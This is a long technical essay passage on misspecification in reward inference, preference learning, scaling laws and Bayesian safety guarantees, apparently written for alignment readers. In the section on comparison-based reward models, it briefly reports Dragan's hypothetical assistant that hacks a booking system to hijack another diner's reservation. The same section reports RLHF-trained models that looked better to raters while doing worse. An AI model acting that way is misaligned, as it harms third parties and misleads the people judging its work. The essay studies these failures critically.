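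Equivalence treats small and large errors alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced it with a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero only if two rewards rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order. They proved that, under the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be close to the true one if and only if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational agent with slightly different preferences would. The same condition holds for maximum causal entropy.

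A wrong value of k satisfies the condition, because changing k has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Even a slightly wrong discount factor violates the condition.

Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the true one is 0.91. Let Φ assign an arbitrary number to each state, and suppose any reward is altered by adding 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each move from state s to state s′. With a discount factor of 0.90, the additions cancel along every path except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so the altered reward predicts the same behaviour as the original and the learner cannot rule it out. With a factor of 0.91, the additions also leave −0.01Φ(s′) at every step. If Φ is 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere, this is a penalty of 10 for each arrival in that state, which could outweigh everything else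 the person cares about.

An error in the dynamics, the probabilities of moving between states, has a similar effect. Suppose the learner thinks that a robot slips 1% of the time. A reward of 99 for slipping and −1 for not slipping would average zero, so adding it changes no prediction. If the robot really slips 2% of the time, the added reward averages 1.

These results concern what a learner can guarantee, and some of them would not apply to a learner that ruled out such strange rewards in advance. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Restricting the set therefore raises the original question again, which is whether the family is well-specified.

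They also proved that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee an accurate reward when the observed behaviour is slightly inaccurate. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with k = 1 and a utility gap of 0.01 between two options chooses the better one 50.25% of the time. If the analyst's estimate of this frequency is half a percentage point too low, she infers the opposite preference. Because the distance measure rescales rewards before comparing them, this error receives the largest possible distance, although it would do very little harm to someone so nearly indifferent.

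### Experiments with wrong models of human choice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They did find that in the worst case, when actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. However, this person must deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which the researchers thought unlikely in practice.

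For more natural cases they proved that

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's real choices and the assumed ones, and c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the reward parameters change. A better model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error. The proof requires the log-likelihood to be strongly concave in these parameters, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it isn't.

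A linear bound can still be loose. For a wrong discount factor, D is at most 2|A|R|γ₁ − γ₂|/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)), where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, this bound is 8.9 nats.

Hong and colleagues tested the theory in three small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. When simulated people overestimated their control or discounted the future too heavily, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than D. To test the theory with real people, they trained a policy to imitate the pooled play of ten volunteers, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred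 reward shrank as the model changed, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large one in the reward.

The two research groups disagree about slightly wrong discount factors because they made different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data single out one reward, and their experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The rewards they considered did not include the altered rewards in the 0.90 and 0.91 example. Skalse and Abate allowed every reward function. They object that squared distance between rewards is a poor measure, since two rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The experiments by Hong and colleagues are good evidence about problems with a few well-chosen unknowns, but they provide little evidence about a learner that has to discover what a person cares about in general.

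Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases because real people's true rewards are unknown, so there is nothing to check the inferences against. Their main test used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior, because it can become confident in the wrong reward. For example, with two equally likely rewards, a learner that keeps its prior has a log-loss of 0.69 nats, while one that comes to assign the true reward a probability of 1% has a log-loss of 4.61 nats.

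In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A correctly modelled bias could even make the reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, the prior had a log-loss of 1.386 nats. Observing drivers who planned seven steps ahead reduced it only to 1.383, because they merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward. When the drivers planned three steps ahead and the learner modelled this correctly, observing them reduced it to 0.690.

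### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models usually infer preferences from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to score responses so that the scores explain the choices. The standard choice model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, is

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

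This is the drinks formula with the difference in scores as the utility gap. It assumes that each response has a single score and that nothing else affects the choice. Under this formula, odds multiply. If people prefer a to b three times out of four, and b to c three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair, so they must prefer a to c with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

Real groups of people may not satisfy this. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Then two thirds of the raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair, however many comparisons it is trained on. Differences between raters can also have the same effect as the missing temperature. If half of the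 raters prefer detailed answers 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.41, which matches neither group's preferences.

A model can also predict people's choices perfectly even when those choices are poor evidence of what they want. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagined an assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and approves. Dragan also cited a study in which the true reward was known. After training on human feedback, raters judged the model's results to be better, but its actual performance had got worse.

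### Direct preference optimisation as a mis-specified estimator

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit the reward model and then train the language model, or policy, to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy. The second stage maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. If the policy could be any distribution over responses, the best one, π, would satisfy

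r(a) = β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + constant.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the right-hand side for r in the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

A real network cannot represent every distribution over responses, so only some rewards have this form for a policy it can represent. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed that when the true reward is not among them, DPO selects the expressible reward that minimises the KL divergence from the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the developers collected, much as the best-fitting line for y = x² depends on where the inputs lie.

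In one example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely. The reference policy has θ = 0 and chooses each response a third of the time. If β is 10 and almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets θ to about 0.1 to match their true reward gap of 1. The probability of the second response, which is the best, then falls from 33% to 30%, that of the first rises to 37%, and the average true reward drops from 1 to 0.97. If most comparisons are between the first two responses instead, DPO sets θ to about −0.05 and the average true reward rises to 1.02. Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward also gives θ ≈ −0.05, whatever the mix of comparisons.

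In this example, the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is perfect, so the error comes only from the policy family. The general analysis is an approximation for large β, which keeps the policy near the reference. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that, with unlimited data and exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO both find the best policy if the reward family contains the true reward and the policy family contains the optimal policy.

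Gopalan and colleagues proposed a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives each response an extra adjustable reward during training. These extra rewards are constrained so that they would not change the policy that RLHF chooses, and they account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on a general set of preferences and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained the model on MMLU-Pro questions instead, accuracy was 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison across three models, though another method, IPO, did better in one of them. Nobody knows the true reward in these tasks, so the experiments cannot confirm the theoretical explanation for why AuxDPO works.

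*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers errors in the Bradley–Terry model itself, by letting a coin flip decide a fraction ε of the comparisons. When ε is 0.1, a true preference of 90% appears as 86%, and the inferred reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.82. According to the paper, DPO's bias is at least proportional to ε, while RLHF leaves an error of order ε² if its reward family is rich enough. The RLHF claim assumes that the family contains a reward within order ε² of the true one. That may not be enough, because a rich family could also contain a reward that reproduces the corrupted frequencies, and fitting by maximum likelihood to the same comparisons would favour that reward. When the reward family is too small, both methods get worse at similar rates.

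### Limited data or a limited model

The reader of Steinhardt's essay who blamed limited data for bad predictions also blamed it for wrong latent variables. The drinks example partly supports this, since the analyst could solve the problem by recording the temperature and adding it to the model. More purchase data without the temperature would not help. Preferences can also be under-specified when the model is correct. In IRL with the right discount factor, the rewards with and without the Φ terms predict the same behaviour.

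Another reader thought that a capable learner would not keep using a wrong model. It would notice that a curve fits better than a line, and it would study human values as a research project in anthropology, trying new hypotheses until one appeared well-specified. This is a good answer when the data show the misfit. If the shop records many purchases a day, daily shares clustered around 90% and 30% strongly suggest that the model is missing something, but with one purchase a day the data can't show the misfit.

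Learning the behavioural model along with the reward runs into the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several attempts to do this instead of adding known biases by hand. It also cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate the reward from the behavioural model. When a person picks the worse of two options, the choice is consistent with both unusual preferences and poor decision-making.

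Dragan accepts that capable models may understand people well. Ten years ago she worried that a robot told to tidy a room would knock down a house of cards, and she now expects a language model to know that the owner values it. She is concerned that developers train systems on a reward inferred from biased feedback rather than on that knowledge. Asking the model what people want is not yet reliable either, since she found that its answer to a moral question could flip with the wording. A learner could therefore have an accurate model of human preferences and still optimise for an inaccurate one.

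### Good prediction in many settings

Steinhardt proposed a stricter standard for latent variables. An inferred value is good if it leads to accurate predictions in a wide range of counterfactual settings, including those an intervention would create, as well as in the setting that supplied the data. The drinks model fails this standard because its predictions are wrong in a heatwave or when someone hands out sunglasses. If a model is wrong about any feature of a person's utility that would change her choice in one of these settings, its predictions there will be wrong.

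The standard is more useful for rejecting a model than for fitting one. No straight line predicts y = x² well over every range, so a mis-specified family may have no good parameter value. Steinhardt also conceded that it is unclear how to train a model to meet the standard, because the learner typically doesn't observe the counterfactual settings. Predicting them requires a model that can also be wrong, so one reader doubted that counterfactuals offer a way around mis-specification.

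Steinhardt and Evans later described a case that the standard cannot settle. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in many different settings, but people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans think standard IRL would get Bob's values wrong even with data from an infinite series of random counterfactual scenarios.

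They mention one proposal that avoids this difficulty by changing the behaviour to be predicted. It infers a person's values only from the choices she would make after long reflection, expert advice or a trial of the options. Such choices are rare in the available data, and nobody has observed whether Bob would still choose to smoke after enough reflection, so that must also be predicted.

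## Whether large neural networks are well-specified

A network with billions of weights can fit almost any curve, including ones like y = x² that a straight line cannot. A developer might therefore hope that large networks are well-specified even where simpler models are not.

Strictly speaking, large neural networks are usually not well-specified. A language model, for example, predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its last step turns scores into probabilities that are all above zero, so it gives every string some probability. If the true distribution gives any string a probability of zero, the model family does not contain that distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that such a model also has some chance of generating false statements. These probabilities can be tiny, so it is more useful to ask how close the best-fitting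 member of the family comes to the true distribution, and on which inputs.

### The case for expressive families

The mathematical case that large neural networks are well-specified rests on universal approximation theorems, which several mathematicians proved around 1990. In a standard version, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy if the layer is wide enough. The theorem does not cover networks of a fixed size or inputs outside the region, and it does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

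Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the functions they compute consist of straight pieces. Such functions can approximate the curve y = x², for example, but no finite number of pieces reproduces it exactly. On [0, 1], ten pieces of equal width that join at points on the curve stay within 0.0025 of it, and a hundred stay within 0.000025. Beyond x = 1, the last of the ten pieces continues as a straight line with a slope of 1.9, so at x = 2 it predicts 2.9 instead of 4.

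The view that large neural networks are well-specified also has empirical support, because their predictions improve steadily with size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described the loss of language models with power laws in the number of parameters and training steps. If the loss on new text keeps falling as networks grow, their predictions must be getting closer to the true distribution.

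Ge and colleagues argued that many problems are now "approximately" well-specified because modern models are so large. They did not test this or say how close the approximation is, and their theorem about maximum likelihood under covariate shift requires the model to be exactly well-specified.

### Obstacles that size does not remove

Amodei and colleagues argued that mis-specification would remain a problem even for the family of all Turing machines, which covers everything a computer program can compute. With a finite dataset, a learner can only choose reliably among machines whose descriptions are below a certain length. If the machine that describes nature is longer, the learner is in the same position as if its family did not contain the truth. There might also be no Turing machine that describes nature.

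A standard bound for classification gives a sense of the lengths involved. Programs of k bits can express at most 2^k rules. If one of these rules is always right, then with probability 1 − δ every rule that fits all n training examples has an error rate of at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

With 95% confidence, 10,000 examples are enough to learn a program of about 140 bits to an error rate of 1%. A million examples are enough for about 14,400 bits, which is less than two kilobytes. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a learner may find a longer program if there is good reason to favor it over the alternatives. The family of all programs is still well-specified if it contains the true one, so the remaining error is estimation error. But for a developer with a fixed dataset, estimation error can do as much harm as mis-specification.

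A larger network cannot recover information that its input lacks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that is not in the photograph, in which case the best possible predictor from photographs has to use the ink. The network's model family may still be well-specified for the diagnosis given the photograph, just as 60% was the correct rate of cold-drink purchases when the temperature was missing. The predictions go wrong when a clinic uses the classifier before any doctor has marked the skin, because the relation between photograph and diagnosis is then different and covariate shift does not hold.

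The world can also change after training. Suppose a model learns from old text who leads a country, and the country then elects someone else. The same question now has a different answer. A large model family contains both the old and the new distribution of answers, but the training data come only from the old one. Adding the date to the input makes the relation between input and answer stable in principle, but every future date then lies outside the training range. Amodei and colleagues described covariate shift as a very strong assumption that a developer cannot test, and worried that relying on it could lead to silent failures. An agent faces a further difficulty because the world it has to model includes the agent itself.

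The architecture of a model can also exclude the right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after both. If the two prompts are equally common and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", the model is wrong at least half of the time, however much text it learns from. A model of this type that uses more preceding words can avoid this error, but the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of words it uses.

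Modern networks use far more context, but they have other limits. They receive text as tokens, so the word DEEPSEEK may arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which generates intermediate reasoning before its answer, spelled the word out and counted one, so this limit does not affect every way of using such networks. Computational hardness is more difficult to avoid. If no efficient algorithm can decrypt a message without the key, no efficient network can either, although it can still give the valid answer "I don't know".

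Finally, training may not find the best model in the family. Kalai and colleagues distinguish a family that cannot represent a concept from one that can but whose trained model fits badly. Either problem can cause a high loss on new text, so to estimate how much of the loss is due to the family, researchers have to compare many models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data.

### The scaling law as a sum of errors

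*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and others, used more than 400 training runs to make such a comparison. It fitted the final loss L, in nats per token, with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants estimated from the runs. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with N parameters. This corresponds to mis-specification error. The third term, B/D^β, arises because training uses a finite sample and a finite number of steps, so it combines estimation and optimisation error. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to another type of language model and labels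 the last two terms "model error" and "training error".

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies their formula to Chinchilla, along with a later fit that *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) obtained from part of the same data.

| Fit | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
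| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

In both fits, the mis-specification error is about 0.08 nats per token. An ideal predictor would give the actual next token a probability about 8% higher, in relative terms, than the best network of this size. Over 500 tokens, roughly a page, the error adds up to 40 nats, so the true distribution would typically give a page of real text about e⁴⁰ times the probability that the network does.

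The term shrinks slowly. With the 2024 constants, halving it takes about seven times as many parameters, and at a trillion parameters it would still be about 0.03 nats. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest models in the fitted data had about 16 billion parameters.

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a chart and found that the published constants fitted these runs badly, mainly because the 2022 paper had rounded the constants. Even the unrounded constants fitted worse than the new estimates, because the optimiser used to fit the scaling law had stopped too early, as members of the original team confirmed. Stopping early also made the reported confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

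*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the 2022 work's advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. E directly affects estimates of how far a network is from the truth, but it does not affect this advice, because E is the same however the budget is divided.

### How the unknown entropy hides the gap

As in the earlier two-cluster example, researchers can measure the loss on new data but not how much of it is KL divergence, because they don't know the entropy. They estimate the entropy as E, the loss they get by extending a fitted curve to infinitely many parameters and tokens. The two fits in the table give values of E that differ by 0.12 nats, which is more than the whole mis-specification error of 0.08 nats. Even in the 2024 fit, E has a standard error of 0.03 nats.

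E also includes any error that all the models in the series share. For example, when the earlier family of independent coins is fitted to an alternating sequence, its loss never falls below 0.693 nats. An analyst who fitted a scaling law would find E = 0.693 and might attribute it to randomness in the data, although the true entropy is zero. Similarly, if every network in a series reads only a limited stretch of preceding text, the resulting error doesn't shrink with N, so it is included in E and can be mistaken for entropy.

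The estimate depends on the formula too. One formula in the 2020 scaling-law paper has no constant term at all, so taken literally it would let the loss fall to zero. More recently, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the 2022 formula is itself mis-specified. Because it adds separate terms for size and data, it implies that extra parameters reduce the loss by the same amount however much data there is. In their grids of training runs, the reduction did depend on the amount of data. They proposed

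L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which is the old formula when k = 1. On their own grid, k came out at about 0.31. Both formulas fitted well within the range of the data, but on three much larger runs the average prediction error was 5.2% with the old formula and 0.7% with the new one.

The new formula also gave a lower floor E when fitted to their grid, 1.14 instead of 1.75. With unlimited data, the loss of the largest network in the grid, which had 4.9 billion parameters, would be about 0.25 above the floor under the old formula and about 0.8 above it under the new one, so the estimated mis-specification error roughly triples. Videau and colleagues do not claim that the lower floor is the true one. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data show the total loss but not how much of it is a constant and how much is a slowly falling term. On the original Chinchilla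 measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas predicted about equally well.

Even if the formula is correct, many sets of constants may fit the data. Using four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for constants that made the 2022 formula fit at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in each set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread comes from imperfect optimisation, but on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that the choice of formula and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions.

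The 0.08 nats is therefore an estimate of how much Chinchilla's loss would fall with unlimited parameters, assuming the 2022 formula holds that far, and not a measurement of the distance to the true distribution.

### Why a small average gap is not enough under shift

Suppose a developer somehow knew that the average KL divergence on the source was only 0.01 nats. The model could still have a divergence of 10 nats on 0.1% of the inputs if it were exactly right on all the others, because 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If such inputs made up 90% of the target, the average divergence on the target would be 9 nats, assuming the model were exactly right on the rest. On a question with one correct answer, a divergence of 10 nats means the model gives that answer a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000.

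If no input is more than C times as common in the target as in the source, the average divergence can grow by a factor of up to C, which is 900 in this example. Amortila and colleagues found the same factor when they studied how distribution shift amplifies mis-specification error in regression.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this outcome. Correcting the model completely on the rare inputs would reduce its average loss by only 0.01 nats, an eighth of the mis-specification error estimated for Chinchilla. Testing may also miss the problem, since a random sample of 1,000 source inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare ones.

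A limit on the divergence at every input would be much more useful. If the divergence were at most 0.01 nats at each input, its average would be at most 0.01 nats under any target distribution. Universal approximation theorems suggest that a large enough network can achieve this within a bounded region, at least when the true relation is continuous. But maximum likelihood minimises the average divergence over the source distribution, so it may select a different member of the model family. A falling loss shows that the average gap is shrinking but gives little information about the largest gaps. Calling large models approximately well-specified could justify trusting them under an arbitrary shift only if it meant that they were close to the truth at every relevant input.

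This calculation shows what an average permits, which may differ from what networks usually do. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models trained on more data also did better on a wide range of shifted test sets.

### When several good fits disagree

Enlarging a family can reduce mis-specification error and make under-specification worse. Suppose an analyst has three noiseless points from y = x², at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. Only one quadratic passes through all three, and it is the true curve. If she allows cubics, every function of the form

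x² + c·x(x − 0.5)(x − 1)

fits perfectly, whatever the value of c. At x = 2 these functions predict 4 + 3c, which can be any number. The larger family still contains the truth, but the three points no longer identify it. A fourth point between 0 and 1 would settle the value of c here, but a network with more parameters than training examples can have the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

D'Amour and colleagues showed that under-specification can cause bad predictions even when the model is exactly right. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate b per day and stays infectious for m days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate b − 1/m, so early data determine only this difference. If infections grow by 10% per day, b = 1.1 and m = 1 fit the data as well as b = 0.15 and m = 20. The first pair predicts that at most about 0.4% of the population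 will be infected at once, and the second predicts about 30%. The forecast therefore depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

They found a similar effect in a mathematical analysis of a simple network with random first-layer weights. Two networks with different random weights had the same error on the source, but a small input shift designed to harm one network could triple its error while barely affecting the other's.

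To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on a much larger set of images. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

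| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |

Copies with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs differed much more in accuracy on corrupted ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. The larger network, BiT, was far more accurate on every kind of image, but accuracy varied less between its copies on pixelated images and more on images with altered contrast. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because BiT also had more training data and all of its copies started from the same pre-trained network. It supports the view that under-specification can persist in larger models, but not that it always gets worse.

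The same problem appeared in a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two copies that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. If mis-specification alone had caused the error on the new camera, both copies should have made much the same mistakes.

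### Hallucination with and without a poor model family

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues showed that these can arise even when the model family contains the true distribution and the training text has no errors, so hallucinations alone do not prove that the family is mis-specified.

Their proof turns the language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing it on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. They prove that

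share of errors generated ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements/number of errors) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements. It is usually small after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss by rescaling those probabilities. For birthdays the middle term is also small, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

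No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model cannot work out a date it has never seen. Alan Turing's method uses the share of training examples that appear exactly once to estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data. If this share is 20%, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to give wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The exact theorem subtracts a correction for sample size, which is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 with a hundred million.

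A larger model family would not prevent these errors. A family that can represent every possible list of birthdays contains the correct list, so it is well-specified. But it also contains every list that matches the training data and differs elsewhere, and nothing in the data favors the correct one. The errors come from dates missing from the training data, so only more data can correct them.

The quantitative predictions are less secure than the mechanism. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined how hallucination, calibration and facts seen only once are related. It drew only qualitative conclusions because the numerical coefficients varied so much with model type, capacity and data. *Innovation* (2026) adds that an earlier version of the bound, from 2023, gives no information for a large enough body of text unless one makes a further assumption about the probabilities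 of facts.

The trigram model's errors have a different cause. For questions with one correct answer among C options, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least

2(1 − 1/C) × the lowest misclassification rate in the family.

In the example with "her mind" and "his mind", C is 2 and no trigram model can achieve a misclassification rate below 1/2, so the error rate is at least 1/2. Repeating both sentences thousands of times in the training text doesn't lower this bound, but using a model family that can take into account the pronoun at the start of the sentence removes it. For birthdays, more data helps but a new model family doesn't.

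Neither result means that every language system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system makes no false statements, but it would be a poor model of the distribution of text.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after further training partly because of how developers evaluate models. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". A larger model family or more data would not correct this fault, because it lies in the objective. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn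 one point and a wrong answer would lose nine, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the model had more than a 90% chance of being right.

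## Guarantees that need the truth among the hypotheses

Some safety proposals describe a learner that weighs many hypotheses by Bayes' rule. They assume that one of these hypotheses is exactly true, not just a good approximation, and has a prior probability above zero. Papers on the subject call this assumption realizability. Because they allow noisy data, the term here means only that the family of hypotheses is well-specified.

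### The mixture bound

A Bayesian mixture gives a sequence x of observations the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses ν and w(ν) is the prior weight of each. A hypothesis may let every observation depend on all the earlier ones, so the data need not be independent. No term in the sum is negative. If the truth μ is one of the hypotheses, it follows that ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)μ(x), and taking logarithms gives

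−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w(μ)).

The left side is the total log-loss of a learner that uses the mixture to predict the sequence one observation at a time. The first term on the right is the total log-loss of a forecaster who knows the truth. The learner loses at most ln(1/w(μ)) more than this forecaster, on every sequence and over all time. If the prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly what a learner might give a 100-bit program, this bound is about 69 nats. The expected number of steps at which the KL divergence between the truth and the prediction exceeds 0.1 nats is then at most 693.

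This bound applies only to a learner that predicts with the whole mixture. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that error bounds for a learner that uses only the most probable hypothesis tend to be of order 1/w, which is about 10³⁰ here.

Suppose the truth is not among the hypotheses, and the nearest hypothesis loses 0.01 nats more per step, on average, than the truth would. By the same argument, the expected excess loss after n steps is at most ln(1/w) + 0.01n, where w is now the weight of the nearest hypothesis. After a million steps, the second term is 10,000 nats. With finitely many hypotheses, the excess loss itself usually grows in proportion to n, because a weighted average cannot give a sequence more probability than the hypothesis that fits it best. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two candidates with probabilities 0.4 and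 0.7, the mixture's excess loss after a million flips is about 20,000 nats.

### Cautious imitation

Cohen and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to design an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. Earlier guarantees for imitation applied to environments that restart, such as a driving simulator that supplies a new car after every crash. Their guarantee also covers environments that never restart, where one early mistake could have permanent effects.

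The imitator has a countable set of models of the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight. At every step, it ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if one kept model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2.

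Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays in the kept set forever. The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities, over all time, is at most

|A|(24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions, so the imitator asks less and less often. Provided that the true policy stays in the set, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's. If the environment also responds the same way whoever chooses the action, events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

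Cohen and colleagues' proof twice relies on the truth being among the hypotheses. To show that queries become rare, they apply the inequality behind the mixture bound to the most probable hypotheses, which lets them replace the unknown true distribution with a quantity the learner can compute, divided by w. To show that the imitator is safe, they use the fact that if the true policy is in the kept set, the lowest probability in that set cannot exceed the true one. When w is zero, the first bound is infinite and the second argument doesn't apply.

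They illustrated the method with a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the models give each feature a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, for a total of 531,441 models. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, on average over 20 runs, and no client quit. The theorem's guarantee is far looser, because it limits the sum of cubed query probabilities only to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, when the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768.

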